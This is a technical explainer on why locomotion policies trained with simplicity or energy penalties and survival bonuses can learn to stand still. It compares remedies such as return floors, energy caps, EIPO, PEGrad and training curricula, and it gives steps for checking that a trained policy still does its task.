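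With the upper estimate of dimension, the starting policies scored 3,758/4.62 ≈ 813 on average, while a motionless walker that collects 1,000 survival points at a dimension of 1 scores 1,000. A random change that froze the walker would therefore have been a good candidate for the 20 that the computer kept. With the lower estimate, the average starting policy scored 3,758/2.13 ≈ 1,764, so freezing would have greatly reduced its score. Freezing could still have improved a weak walker's score, because at a dimension of 2.13, any gait that earns less than 2,130 points scores worse than standing still.

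Standing still scored higher than the walks that training found, but a gait that repeated exactly could score much higher than standing. The hinge in the earlier example, which jumps between five states, had an upper dimension of 1.7. A walker that repeated itself as exactly, with the same upper dimension, would score nearly 2,000 if it still earned 3,359 points.

A walker that has stopped is unlikely to discover such a gait by small changes. Ignoring the effort penalty, walking at $v$ metres per second for 1,000 steps earns $1{,}000(1+v)$ points. Moving therefore beats standing at a dimension of 1 only if

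$$D < 1+v .$$

To score higher than standing still, a walker moving at 2.4 metres per second can have a dimension of up to 3.4, but at 0.2 metres per second its dimension must stay below 1.2. A smooth loop has an upper dimension of about 4, so on that estimate it would beat standing only above 3 metres per second. The first slow steps away from standing usually lower the score, so a walker can improve on its initial gait by standing still and then get stuck there, even if a fast, regular walk would score higher.

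### How far the averages can be trusted

Both implied returns are too high for walkers that never moved. A motionless walker earns at most 1,000 points, and each further point takes 8 millimetres of forward movement. The four standing walkers trained with the upper estimate must have moved forward about 2.8 metres on average.

The training score rewards moving first and then freezing, because it counts the return from the first step but the dimension only after step 200. A walker that moved at the starting policies' average speed for 200 steps and then froze would earn about 1,550 points at a dimension of 1. That is better than standing throughout and, under the upper estimate, better than the average walk. Gillen and Byl do not say whether any walker did this.

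The explanation cannot account for the 2,320 points given by the lower estimate. To earn that many, the three "standing" walkers would have had to cover 10.6 metres on average, more than half as far as the walking ones. The returns that Gillen and Byl measured with slight noise imply about 1,970 points, which is also too high. Some of the three may have walked for a while before stopping. If they stopped after several hundred steps, they would have earned a good return over 1,000 steps but looked motionless for most of the 10,000 steps used to measure dimension.

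These doubts affect the two conclusions differently. If the three walkers trained with the lower estimate had stood still throughout, they would have scored about 1,000 instead of 2,320, which would strengthen the evidence for a trap. Applying the same correction to the upper estimate would reverse the ranking, since 1,000 is slightly below the average walk's score of 1,084.

The published figures for the upper estimate are also inconsistent. If six walkers average 3.10 with a standard deviation of 0.93, and the other four average about 1.0, the standard deviation over all ten must be at least 1.2, but the paper gives 0.95. Either one of the figures is wrong or the spread was calculated in some other way. The average of a set of ratios also differs from the ratio of the averages, and the scores during training came from shorter recordings than the dimensions in the table. The comparison is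 reliable enough to show that walking and standing scored similarly under the upper estimate, but not to show which scored higher on a particular seed.

### The survival bonus

Standing could compete with walking only because of the survival bonus. The hopper has the same default bonus as the walker, according to its Farama Foundation page, but the half-cheetah has none. Its reward is forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of squared torques, and its episodes never end early. A motionless half-cheetah therefore earns zero at best, and dividing its reward by a low dimension can't raise it above zero. Gillen and Byl report no half-cheetahs that stood still.

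If neither walker falls, the bonus cancels out when the objective subtracts a penalty, but not when it divides. The full 1,000 points then count towards the score of a walker with a dimension of 1, but only 323 count towards the score of one with a dimension of 3.1. Taking 1,000 points off both returns under the upper estimate changes the scores to

$$\text{walking: } \frac{2{,}359}{3.10}\approx 761, \qquad \text{standing: } \frac{350}{1.0}\approx 350 .$$

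Walking would then have scored more than twice as much as standing.

Mania and colleagues had already found that survival bonuses make ARS policies stand still for a thousand steps, even without a simplicity term. They call these policies likely local optima, meaning that small changes make them worse although much better policies exist. With a bonus of one point per step, a walker that moves at 1 metre per second and falls after 300 steps earns 600 points, compared with 1,000 for standing still. Without the bonus, the same walker earns 300 points and standing still earns none, so training favours walking. They therefore subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when testing the finished policies.

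The bonus also makes some published scores hard to interpret. The simulated humanoid gets 5 points per step for staying up, so it can score almost 5,000 by standing for a whole episode, and more than 5,000 if it falls forwards at the very end. Earlier researchers had used 5,280 as the score at which a humanoid had learned its task. Mania and colleagues raised this to 6,000 because they did not think such thresholds meant much for locomotion.

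They suggest that the bonus was originally meant to help policies that choose actions at random. Their random actions keep such policies from ever standing completely still. An ARS policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it can hold a pose indefinitely.

Removing the bonus does not suit every training method. Reda and colleagues used TD3, which trains neural networks, to train a heavier version of the walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, running ten seeds for each. They tested all the policies without the bonus to make the comparison fair. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walker hardly ever discovered a basic gait and tended to fall forwards, while with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step. Even for ARS, subtracting the bonus was only a partial remedy, as Mania and colleagues' walkers reached high returns on only about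 20 per cent of 100 seeds.

The way a policy controls the joints also affects how likely it is to learn to stand still. Many robot policies output a target angle for each joint, which a simple controller converts into torque. Reda and colleagues found that this makes standing still easier to learn, because constant target angles are enough to hold a standing posture and collect the bonus.

Gillen and Byl's two papers don't mention subtracting the bonus in training, but the companion paper describes the hopper's reward as speed minus a small penalty on actions, with no bonus. If they did subtract it, standing still would have earned almost nothing in training, and all seven walkers that stopped would have been stuck at a poor policy. However, their hoppers suggest that they left it in.

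### Hoppers that stood still without a simplicity term

Even when scored on plain return, ARS produced a good hopper on only about half of the seeds. Gillen and Byl note that some of the other hoppers learned to stand still. The ten hoppers averaged 2,063 points, with a standard deviation of 1,052. Five hoppers that stood still and scored about 1,000 points each, and five that hopped and scored about 3,100 each, would give nearly the same figures, as would other mixtures.

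Standing still was a trap in this case, since hopping earned about three times as much and nothing in the score favoured simplicity. The same is true of any walker that stands still under the plain return. An engineer whose robot stands still after a simplicity term is added therefore cannot assume that the term caused it, and needs to know how many runs stand still without the term.

The standing hoppers also made the average dimension misleading. The lower mesh dimension averaged 1.03 over these ten seeds, below the 1.13 that Gillen and Byl later got by training hoppers on that measure. From the dimensions alone, a reader might conclude that plain training produced the simplest hopping.

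Gillen and Byl needed ten working hoppers to start from, so for the main experiment they replaced these policies with hoppers trained on the return divided by the *madogram*, a version of their quicker estimate of dimension. Those hoppers averaged 3,449 points with a standard deviation of only 146. The policies in the hopper's starting row of the main results had therefore already been trained with a simplicity term, so the hopper's losses of 13 to 15 per cent measure the effect of switching to a different term rather than adding one to a return-only baseline.

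Training with the simplicity term produced fewer standing hoppers than plain training did. The madogram adds little reward for standing still. It compares movement over two steps with movement over one, and it cannot go below 1, because the average movement over two steps cannot be more than twice the average over one. The trained hoppers had a madogram value of 1.02 while hopping, so becoming smoother could have raised their score by only about 2 per cent, while stopping would have lost them about two thirds of their return. This explains why the term did no harm, but whether it helped is less certain. Gillen and Byl suggest that it might make ARS more consistent, but say they would need many more runs to support that claim.

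### Neural-network policies

Tables of multipliers are unusually simple policies, so the results might not have carried over to neural networks. In *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gillen, Ozmen and Byl (2021) took networks from a public collection and adjusted them by random search. The networks had been trained by six common methods, including SAC and PPO. Each network received 200 updates over 25,600 episodes. The four simulated robots were heavier versions of the walker, half-cheetah and hopper, and a four-legged figure called the ant.

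Some networks were tuned on return alone, and others on return divided by the average of the lower and upper dimensions. The next table gives averages across the six training methods, calculated from each method's results.

| Robot | Dimension: original / tuned with dimension | Return: original | Return: tuned on return alone | Return: tuned with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4.8 / 3.1 | 1,896 | 2,116 | 1,994 |
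| Half-cheetah | 4.1 / 2.8 | 2,733 | 2,848 | 2,745 |
| Hopper | 3.9 / 2.6 | 2,075 | 2,482 | 2,545 |
| Ant | 5.3 / 3.9 | 2,930 | 3,042 | 2,919 |

Tuning with the dimension term lowered the dimension of all 24 networks. Return rose in 14 cases and fell by at most 8 per cent in the other 10. Gillen and colleagues describe this as a significant reduction in dimension without significant loss of performance.

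Comparison with the original networks hides much of the return lost to the dimension term, because extra training on return alone also improved those networks. Against networks with the same amount of extra training, the dimension term lowered return in 17 of 24 cases, by up to 11 per cent. The paper gives no dimensions for the networks tuned on return alone, so it is also unclear how much of the fall in dimension came from the extra training.

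One of the walkers may have learned to stand still. It was originally trained with a method called A2C and walked badly, with an average return of 785 that varied widely between episodes. After tuning with the dimension term, its average return was 997, with a standard deviation of 2, and its dimension was 1.21. This version of the walker task also gives 1 point per step for staying up, so a walker that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about the same. Gillen and colleagues do not say that it stood still, and they count the result as an improvement in return.

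The tuned walker that may have been standing still had a score, its return divided by its dimension, of 824. That beat most of the other five, which ranged from 513 to 861. A walker that earned 1,000 points by standing, at a dimension of 1, would have beaten all six. Yet five of the six had returns of about 2,000 or more, so they were clearly still walking. Training can therefore fail to reach a do-nothing policy even when that policy would score best, though it can also settle on one that does not score best.

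### The weight hidden in the ratio

Gillen and colleagues also tried adding return and dimension, in linear and quadratic forms. These versions worked to some extent but needed fairly precise coefficient tuning, while dividing needed none.

Dividing removes the tuning by letting the current policy set the weight. Suppose that the current policy has return $R$ and dimension $D$, and a new one has $R'$ and $D'$. The new policy scores higher when $R'/D' > R/D$. Multiplying by $D'$ and rearranging gives

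$$R' - \lambda D' > 0, \qquad \text{where } \lambda = \frac{R}{D} .$$

With $\lambda=R/D$, the current policy scores zero on this subtracted objective, since $R-\lambda D = R-R = 0$. The new policy therefore has a higher ratio than the current one exactly when it scores higher on the subtracted objective.

This weight changes with the measure and during training. For the average starting walker of 2020, it was 1,764 points per unit of lower dimension and 813 per unit of upper dimension. The weight rises as training improves the ratio, so each further reduction in dimension justifies giving up more return. Dividing saves the engineer from choosing a weight, but the resulting weight may be a poor one for the task because it doesn't depend on how much return the engineer would give up for simpler motion.

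### Negative returns on a robot arm

The ratio fails when returns are negative, as Gillen and colleagues found with four tasks for the Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm loses a point for every step until it has reached its goal. Because dividing a negative return rewards a higher dimension, they multiplied instead:

$$\text{maximise } R \times D .$$

An arm with a return of −6 scores −12 at a dimension of 2 and −18 at a dimension of 3, so the simpler motion gets the higher score.

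| Task | Original return | Return after tuning with dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | −2 | −1 |
| Pushing a block | −6 | −7 |
| Picking up and placing a block | −6 | −11 |
| Sliding a block | −22 | −41 |

The reaching task shows the benefit most clearly. The original arm got its hand into the target region but kept shaking there, which did not reduce its reward because the reward depended only on being inside the region. The tuned arm made the same movement smoothly. In the example Gillen and colleagues show, both arms earned exactly the same return.

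In the picking and sliding tasks, the arm took nearly twice as long to succeed or failed more often. Gillen and colleagues say some loss is expected because they trained on a modified reward. But the tuned arms do not seem to have scored better on the modified reward either. The original picking arm had a return of about −6 and a dimension of 1.63, for a score of about −6 × 1.63 ≈ −9.8. With a return of −11, the tuned arm would need a dimension below 0.9 to match that. The original sliding arm scored about −22 × 1.89 ≈ −41.6, and the tuned arm would need a dimension of almost 1 to match it. Gillen and colleagues describe the reductions in dimension on the arm tasks as modest.

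These products of averages are only approximate, but they suggest that both arms got worse on the objective they were trained on. The tasks were hard even without a dimension term. Random search on return alone had not significantly improved the arms, and none of the training methods in the public collection could solve the tasks without an extra technique for learning from failed attempts. An arm that keeps still also earns no survival bonus and loses a point at every step. The losses on these two tasks therefore look like failures of training, with no sign that doing nothing had become the better policy.

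## Training methods that protect the task

A robot can learn to stand still because the objective favours standing still or because training gets stuck there. Some remedies change the objective so that a policy that fails the task can no longer score best. Others keep the final objective but change how training reaches it, which helps only if that objective already favours a working policy.

### A floor on return

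Bohez and colleagues minimise a cost $C$ on the condition that the return $R$ is at least $R_{\min}$. Ordinary training methods need a single score, so they multiply the margin over the floor by a *task weight* $w$:

$$L = w\,(R - R_{\min}) - C .$$

Training adjusts the policy to raise $L$ and adjusts $w$, which cannot be negative, to lower it. If the return is below the floor, the margin is negative, so $L$ falls without limit as $w$ grows, and $w$ keeps growing until the policy's return reaches the floor. If the return is above the floor, $L$ is lowest at $w=0$, where only the cost counts. The policy with the highest $L$ under the worst possible $w$ is therefore the lowest-cost policy that meets the floor.

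$L$ changes with $w$ at the rate $R-R_{\min}$, so each update is

$$w \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; w - \eta\,(R - R_{\min})\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Dividing $L$ by $w$ gives $R - C/w$ plus a constant, so the penalty weight is $\lambda = 1/w$. Suppose that a robot has to average 0.5 metres per second but manages only 0.3, with $w=500$ and $\eta=100$. The update raises $w$ to 520, which lowers $\lambda$ from 0.0020 to 0.0019. The penalty keeps shrinking until the robot exceeds 0.5 metres per second, then grows again.

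An untrained robot scores far below the floor, so $w$ can become very large and cause swings in $L$ that make training unstable. Bohez and colleagues therefore divide $L$ by $w+1$, which turns it into a weighted average of the task margin and the penalty. They start with nearly all the weight on the task, so the penalty has little effect while the robot is learning to move.

A robot could meet a minimum average speed of 0.5 metres per second by running at 1 metre per second half the time and standing still for the rest. To prevent this, the method applies the minimum in every state and trains a neural network to give each state its own weight $w$. With one $w$ for all states, the simulated Minitaur alternated between moving too slowly and using too much power before training stabilised. With separate weights, it kept closer to the required speed and used slightly less power.

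The next table compares this method with $\lambda=0.001$, the fixed weight that came closest to each target speed. The fixed-weight runs are the earlier ones with capped reward.

| Target (m/s) | Fixed weight: speed / power | Floor: speed / power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 m/s / 104 W | 0.11 m/s / 127 W |
| 0.2 | 0.19 m/s / 210 W | 0.23 m/s / 107 W |
| 0.3 | 0.36 m/s / 155 W | 0.34 m/s / 90 W |
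| 0.4 | 0.46 m/s / 196 W | 0.45 m/s / 133 W |
| 0.5 | 0.63 m/s / 251 W | 0.55 m/s / 143 W |

With the floor, speeds stayed within 0.05 metres per second of the target, and power use ranged from 90 to 143 watts. For targets of 0.2 metres per second and above, the floor cut power use by roughly a third to a half, though at 0.5 some of the reduction came from moving more slowly.

The method does not always find the policy that uses the least power. At the lowest target, a floor of 0.1 metres per second, the floor kept the robot moving, but the trained gait used 127 watts. The gait trained for 0.3 metres per second also satisfies that floor and used only 90 watts.

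Bohez and colleagues also trained a single policy that took the target speed as an input. It stayed within 0.05 metres per second of every target up to 0.5, but at 0.5 it used 361 watts, two and a half times as much as the policy trained for that speed alone. It changed speed mainly by changing the robot's stride length. At a target of 0.6, outside the training range, longer strides made the robot's legs collide with its body, and it fell short of the target while using 774 watts.

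When better performance takes more effort, training does not push a policy above the floor. The walking humanoid therefore slowed down until it earned little more than its floor of 0.9 points per step. Over whole episodes, which include the effort of getting started, it averaged only 0.869. A floor is too low if the engineer would be disappointed by performance at that level.

A floor also does not solve the problem of a non-convex Pareto front. In the earlier example of standing, walking slowly and sprinting, a floor of 0.3 makes the slow walk, with its return of 0.4, the simplest policy that meets it. But the slow walk is not optimal for any value of $w$, so adjusting $w$ would make training alternate between standing and sprinting.

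The condition can be about something other than the main task. Bohez and colleagues rewarded a real robot arm for reaching a target among obstacles, and required that a cube in its gripper be visible to a camera 95 per cent of the time. Holding the cube still in front of the camera would have met the condition but earned little reward for reaching. Training first put all the weight on visibility, then shifted about 80 per cent of it to reaching, and the arm learned to steer around the obstacles without hiding the cube.

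### A cap on energy

An engineer can use the same mathematics to maximise task return while limiting energy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, did this for BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimetres tall. With a cap $C_{\max}$ on the energy used in an episode, the penalty weight follows

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - C_{\max})\bigr),$$

so it grows while the robot is over its budget and shrinks when it is under. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\eta$, but its objective implies a plus.) A second limit keeps the gait symmetrical, because without it the robot walked unnaturally.

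A robot that stands still satisfies any reasonable energy cap, so under a cap only the task reward favours walking. A floor on return rules out standing still directly. The two methods also fail differently when the constraint is too strict. If no policy can reach the floor, $w$ keeps growing, the penalty fades, and training favours task performance even when it wastes energy. If no policy that performs the task can stay within the cap, $\lambda$ keeps growing until saving energy outweighs the task.

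The cap therefore matters a great deal, and Huang and colleagues had to search for it. An ordinary controller used about 100 joules in a 24-second episode at 0.1 metres per second. They trained policies with caps of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60, the lowest at which the robot learned to stay up about as long as the ordinary controller within 1,500 rounds. In a finer search, they found that 50 joules also worked. Each faster walking speed needed its own cap, 70 joules at 0.15 metres per second and 80 at 0.2.

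Staying up is a weak test for choosing a cap, because a robot that stands still also passes. Huang and colleagues measured speed afterwards, and their robot walked at close to the commanded speeds. In the training simulator, it used 30 to 45 per cent less power than a policy trained by PPO with a fixed-weight energy penalty. On the real robot, it averaged 1.75 watts, compared with 3.91 for PPO, at almost the same speed. They picked runs with similar speeds for this comparison, and power varied widely between runs.

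Of nine fixed penalty weights tested, from 0.001 to 0.1, the low ones saved little energy and the high ones made the robot fall often. An adaptive weight did better, partly because it starts at zero and changes during training, so the robot can learn to walk before the penalty becomes strong. The step size $\eta$ for adjusting the weight made little difference. With $\eta$ at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, energy use settled near 60 joules, averaged over ten seeds.

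Training became harder when Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance. The robot fell much sooner, and none of the three methods they tried with all five limits kept self-collision within its limit. They suggest that a humanoid has fewer workable gaits than a four-legged robot because its feet support it over a smaller area, so each extra limit rules out more of those gaits.

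### A second policy as the standard

An engineer may not know what return a task allows. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, get the floor from a second policy trained on the task alone. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), solves

$$\text{minimise } C(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} R(\pi') .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that the engineer will use and $\pi'$ is the comparison policy. Each round of training has four steps:

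1. Run both policies in the simulator.
2. Adjust $\pi$ to raise $w R(\pi) - C(\pi)$.
3. Adjust $\pi'$ to raise $R(\pi')$.
4. Raise $w$ if $\pi$ earned less task reward than $\pi'$, and lower it if $\pi$ earned more.

The floor therefore rises as the comparison policy improves. In one experiment, the Go1 robot had to run forward as fast as possible. The table gives its peak speeds in simulation, from three seeds per setting.

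| Method | Peak speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 |
| PPO without an energy penalty | 2.12 |
| PPO with one of eight fixed weights | 1.37 to 1.64 |

On the real robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating, while a PPO policy trained with a fixed weight reached about 1.5.

The policy $\pi$ ran 0.74 metres per second faster than PPO trained on task reward alone. A rule that only makes $\pi$ match the performance of task-only training cannot explain this difference. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that changing the weight of the energy term during training helped. On rough ground, PPO performed badly without an energy term, which suggests that saving energy can also help a robot learn. A comparison policy trained on task reward alone would therefore probably have set a low standard there. EIPO still followed commands above 0.4 metres per second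 much better than PPO with a tuned weight, and used less energy.

EIPO's main weakness is that if the comparison policy gets stuck standing still, $\pi$ can match it by standing still too. EIPO also does not guarantee the lowest energy use. On flat ground at low speeds, it used more energy than tuned PPO but earned more task reward, which Mahankali and colleagues meant to prioritise. Some tuning remained, since they started the energy weight at 0.005 for some tasks and 0.0002 for others. Running a second policy also doubles the number of simulated trials in each round.

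A penalty on power gives a robot an incentive to end the episode early by falling, so Mahankali and colleagues added a survival bonus worth 200 watts to the energy term. A robot that stands still on less power than that earns reward without doing the task. With a fixed weight, this reward counts towards the same total as the task reward, but EIPO compares the two policies on task reward alone.

### Projecting the energy gradient

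The method of Peri and colleagues, called Projecting Energy Gradients (PEGrad), needs neither a floor nor a second policy. A policy is a list of numbers, and training changes them a little at a time. Let $u$ be the direction of change that raises task return fastest, and $v$ the direction that lowers energy use fastest. PEGrad removes from $v$ the part that lies along $u$:

$$v_\perp = v - \frac{u\cdot v}{u\cdot u}\,u .$$

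What remains is perpendicular to $u$, so a very small step along it leaves the return unchanged. The full change to the policy is proportional to

$$u + \min\left(1, \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert v_\perp\rVert}\right) v_\perp ,$$

which keeps the energy part from being larger than the task part.

Take a policy with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and let $u=(2,0)$ and $v=(-3,4)$. Adding them, as an ordinary penalty with a weight of 1 would, gives $(-1,4)$. This moves $x$ the wrong way and lowers the return. PEGrad computes $u\cdot v=-6$ and $u\cdot u=4$, so

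$$v_\perp = (-3,4) + 1.5\,(2,0) = (0,4).$$

The vector $(4,4)$ is twice as long as $u$, so PEGrad halves it and moves along $(2,2)$. The return rises as fast as it would along $u$ alone, and energy use still falls because $v\cdot(2,2)=2$ is positive.

Energy use does not always fall. If $v$ were $(-3,1)$, PEGrad would move along $(2,1)$, and $v\cdot(2,1)=-5$, so the robot would use more energy. The method allows this increase because it prioritises the task over saving energy.

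The protection is exact only for infinitely small steps. Suppose the true change in return is $2x-y^2$, which has the same $u$ at the starting point. A step of $0.1\times(2,2)$ changes $x$ and $y$ by 0.2 each and raises the return by 0.36, while a step along $u$ alone raises it by 0.40. The shortfall grows with the square of the step length, so a step ten times as long gives no gain, compared with 4 along $u$.

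In practice, $u$ and $v$ are also estimates from small batches of data. Peri and colleagues pass the combined direction to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each number separately, so the step that training takes is no longer exactly perpendicular to $u$. Near a peak in the return, $u$ shrinks towards zero, and the limit on the energy part makes that part shrink too. A policy at a poor peak can stay there, since PEGrad does nothing to push it towards a better one.

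Peri and colleagues tested PEGrad on ten simulated tasks with three seeds each. They report that it cut energy use by 64 per cent compared with training on the task alone, at similar returns. The introduction gives this figure as an average, but the conclusion gives it as a maximum ("up to 64%"). On four of the six tasks with a simulated dog or quadruped, PEGrad achieved a better combination of return and torque than any of the fixed weights they tested.

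The limit on the energy part seems essential. An alternative version without it removed the conflicting part of $v$ only when $v$ and $u$ pointed in opposing directions, and otherwise added them unchanged. Its policies earned almost no return on any of the four humanoid tasks. Peri and colleagues tentatively suggest that energy saving dominated training without the limit.

On the real Go2, a policy trained with PEGrad drew 20 per cent less current when walking than one trained with a hand-tuned penalty, but no less when standing. Outdoors, in two trials per surface, it saved about 25 per cent on concrete and 8 per cent on grass, but the robot sometimes moved more slowly than commanded, which makes the savings harder to interpret.

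PEGrad protects only what the task reward measures. In early experiments for the Go2, one policy reduced its torque by walking on two legs and dragging the other two. After Peri and colleagues added a symmetry term, another policy hopped. They eventually added a reward for moving like the factory controller, so the final gaits depended on recordings of a robot that already walked well. They propose ranking the aims in a strict order and projecting each one against those above it, but have not tested this.

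### Changing the order of training

A simplicity term is most likely to do harm early in training, when moving takes a lot of effort and earns little reward. The simplest remedy is to learn the task first and add the term later, but 7 of Gillen and Byl's 20 walkers still failed under this approach. A good starting gait offers little protection when standing still scores about as well under the new objective.

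In *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023) based the effort penalty on performance instead of switching it on at a set time. They trained simulated human bodies with 18 to 90 muscles to walk at 1.2 metres per second. An effort weight strong enough to produce economical walking late in training made performance collapse if they applied it from the start.

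One method starts the weight on behavioural simplicity at zero and keeps a running average of task return. After each episode, the weight rises if the average is above a threshold and falls if it is below. The steps become smaller each time performance recovers, which damps the swings. This works much like the return floor used by Bohez and colleagues, except that the size of each step doesn't depend on how far the return falls short.

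When the penalty's weight changes, training methods that reuse old experience are left with stored rewards that reflect an outdated penalty. Schumacher and colleagues therefore recalculate the effort cost each time they draw an old step from storage.

The threshold has to be higher than what standing still earns. At speed $v$ below the target, their speed reward is

$$\exp\left(-(v-1.2)^2\right),$$

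which pays 0.24 per step for standing and 1 for walking at 1.2 metres per second. With a threshold below 0.24 per step, the effort weight could keep rising on a body that never walked.

The same reward and schedule produced walking in all four bodies. The simplest body walked an average of 10.4 metres on uneven ground not used in training, while a reflex-based controller averaged 2.5 metres. A constant effort weight sometimes also gave low muscle activity, but the gaits were less like human walking. Schumacher and colleagues chose the most human-like policy from ten seeds for each body, so these results show what the method can achieve but not how reliably it does so.

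Another approach is to make the task easier while leaving the penalty strong. In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) attached invisible springs to simulated figures. One kept the figure from falling sideways and another pushed it forward to the required speed. With this help, even a clumsy figure could move without large torques.

They tried two ways of withdrawing the help. In one, the computer searches for the largest reduction at which the current policy keeps 60 per cent of the return it earned with full help, then trains until the policy recovers to 80 per cent before reducing the help again. In the other, the forces follow a fixed schedule and weaken by a quarter every three seconds within an episode. The schedule moves on once the figure can balance for six seconds and its average return reaches 70 per cent of the return with full help.

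Yu and colleagues added the test on return because a figure could pass the balance test by standing still. For their walking biped, the reward per step is a survival bonus of 4 points, minus 3 points for each metre per second of error in speed and minus 0.4 times the size of the torques. At a target of 1 metre per second, standing earns at most 1 point per step. If the fully assisted walker earns 3 points per step, the test requires 2.1, so standing fails.

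Without the springs' assistance, the trained figures failed to move forward, keep their balance, or both. But once the springs are removed, the objective is the same as if they had never been used. If standing still scores best under it, a figure that learned to walk with help can still stop walking in the final round of training.

### Penalties per metre

A penalty on power is lowest when a robot stands still. A penalty on energy per metre is not. Suppose that moving at speed $v$ takes $50+200v^2$ watts. The energy per metre is then

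$$\frac{50 + 200v^2}{v} = \frac{50}{v} + 200v .$$

This is 520 joules at 0.1 metres per second, 200 at 0.5 and 250 at 1, and it grows without limit as the robot slows to a stop. The penalty alone now favours a moderate speed.

Dividing by speed also makes the penalty more even across commands, which is why Liang and colleagues did it. In this example, following a command of 1 metre per second takes 2.5 times as much power as following one of 0.5 metres per second, but only 1.25 times as much energy per metre.

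A robot could exploit their bonus by drifting without moving its joints. Dividing by the commanded speed instead of the actual speed prevents this, but standing still then scores best on the energy term again. Energy per metre also doesn't measure some qualities an engineer may want. Schumacher and colleagues tried such a term for their simulated humans, and the walking looked less natural than with their adaptive weight.

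### Why potential-based shaping does not help

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one way of adding rewards never changes which policy is best. The engineer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, by which training multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Over an episode, the additions sum to

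$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. It depends on where the robot starts but not on what it does.

Such a term could reward a robot for moving towards a goal early in training without creating a new optimum. But it cannot create a lasting preference for simplicity. If a smooth gait and a jerky one both earn 3,000 points of discounted return from the same start, shaping adds the same number to both, so they remain tied. It also cannot correct a penalty that is too heavy. If standing still is the best policy under the penalised reward, it is still the best after shaping.

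A simplicity term has a lasting effect only if it changes how some policies rank. The engineer can limit which rankings it changes, for example by using the term only to choose among policies that reach a minimum task reward.

### Choosing a method

An engineer who knows what counts as success should set a floor on return. For example, a delivery robot that has to keep up with a person needs a minimum speed. The floor should be higher than the best return a policy can get by doing nothing, including any survival bonus. If brief lapses matter, the floor should apply in every state. If the trained robot wastes energy and $w$ is at its upper limit, the floor is probably too high for that robot or training method to reach.

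A cap on energy use suits an engineer with a fixed energy budget. A 100 watt-hour battery that must last two hours allows an average of 50 watts. It is safer to start the cap at a working controller's energy use and lower it in steps, testing the task each time, than to start at 50 watts. If the robot can no longer do the task before the cap reaches 50 watts, the engineer needs a larger battery, a better training method or an easier task.

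Engineers who know only that the task matters more than energy can use PEGrad or EIPO. PEGrad adds little computation and needs no second policy, but the task reward has to include everything the robot must not sacrifice, such as using all four legs. EIPO compares actual returns, so it can correct a loss of task reward that builds up over many small steps. It is worth the extra simulation if training on the task alone already produces a good policy.

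If the robot cannot learn the task even without a simplicity term, these methods have no working policy to protect. Physical assistance can help then, and the engineer can combine it with a floor or a cap. If the robot learns the task but loses it when the penalty is introduced, the engineer can check whether the old gait still scores higher than standing still under the full objective. If it does, a slower schedule may help. Otherwise, the engineer has to change the objective.

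## Checking whether the trained policy still does the task

None of these training methods guarantees a working controller, so an engineer has to test the trained policy. Each of the five steps below guards against a different mistake in interpreting the results. A robot can pass the first few steps and still do the task badly, so the engineer should also look for partial collapse.

### Step 1: Score the do-nothing policy on every metric

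Doing nothing can score best on other metrics as well as on simplicity measures. Suppose one walker moves at 2 metres per second and falls halfway through one episode in five, while another stands still throughout. Suppose also that the moving walker has an upper mesh dimension of 3.1, the average for Gillen and Byl's walkers that kept walking under that measure.

| Metric | Walking | Standing |
|---|---|---|
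| Share of episodes with a fall | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average episode length (steps) | 900 | 1,000 |
| Upper mesh dimension | 3.1 | 1 |
| Return / dimension | 871 | 1,000 |
| Return | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| Distance (m) | 14.4 | 0 |

The standing walker wins on the first four metrics. An engineer who reported only those would conclude that it was the better controller.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns this comparison into a rule. Let $f$ be a metric on which higher is better, $a_\varnothing$ an agent that does nothing and $a_{\text{ref}}$ a working one. The metric can serve as a headline result only if

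$$f(a_\varnothing) + \varepsilon \le f(a_{\text{ref}})$$

for some margin $\varepsilon > 0$, and no training loop should optimise a metric that fails. The rule came from tests of software that moves database programs from Oracle to another system, PostgreSQL. An empty translation had outscored the real one on every headline metric published until then. One metric compared the outputs of the old and new programs and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match, and 11 of the first 20 Oracle programs produced no output.

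Simplicity measures that fail this rule are still worth reporting, but only next to a task metric that passes it.

Doing nothing can also score well because it is sometimes the right response. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examines τ-bench, which tests software agents on customer-service requests. An agent that returned immediately passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail ones. In some tasks the agent should refuse a refund and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that never acts produces the correct result. Similarly, a legged robot tested on random speed commands can get credit for standing still whenever the command is close to zero, so the engineer should report results for those commands separately.

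### Step 2: Measure task success separately

A policy's score on the training objective can rise even as its task performance gets worse, if its behaviour becomes simpler. The engineer therefore needs a definition of success that leaves out the simplicity term and any survival bonus. For the walker, success could mean covering 10 metres in eight seconds without falling. Checking this takes little extra work, because the current version of the Farama Foundation's simulator reports the walker's position and lists the rewards for speed, survival and control separately.

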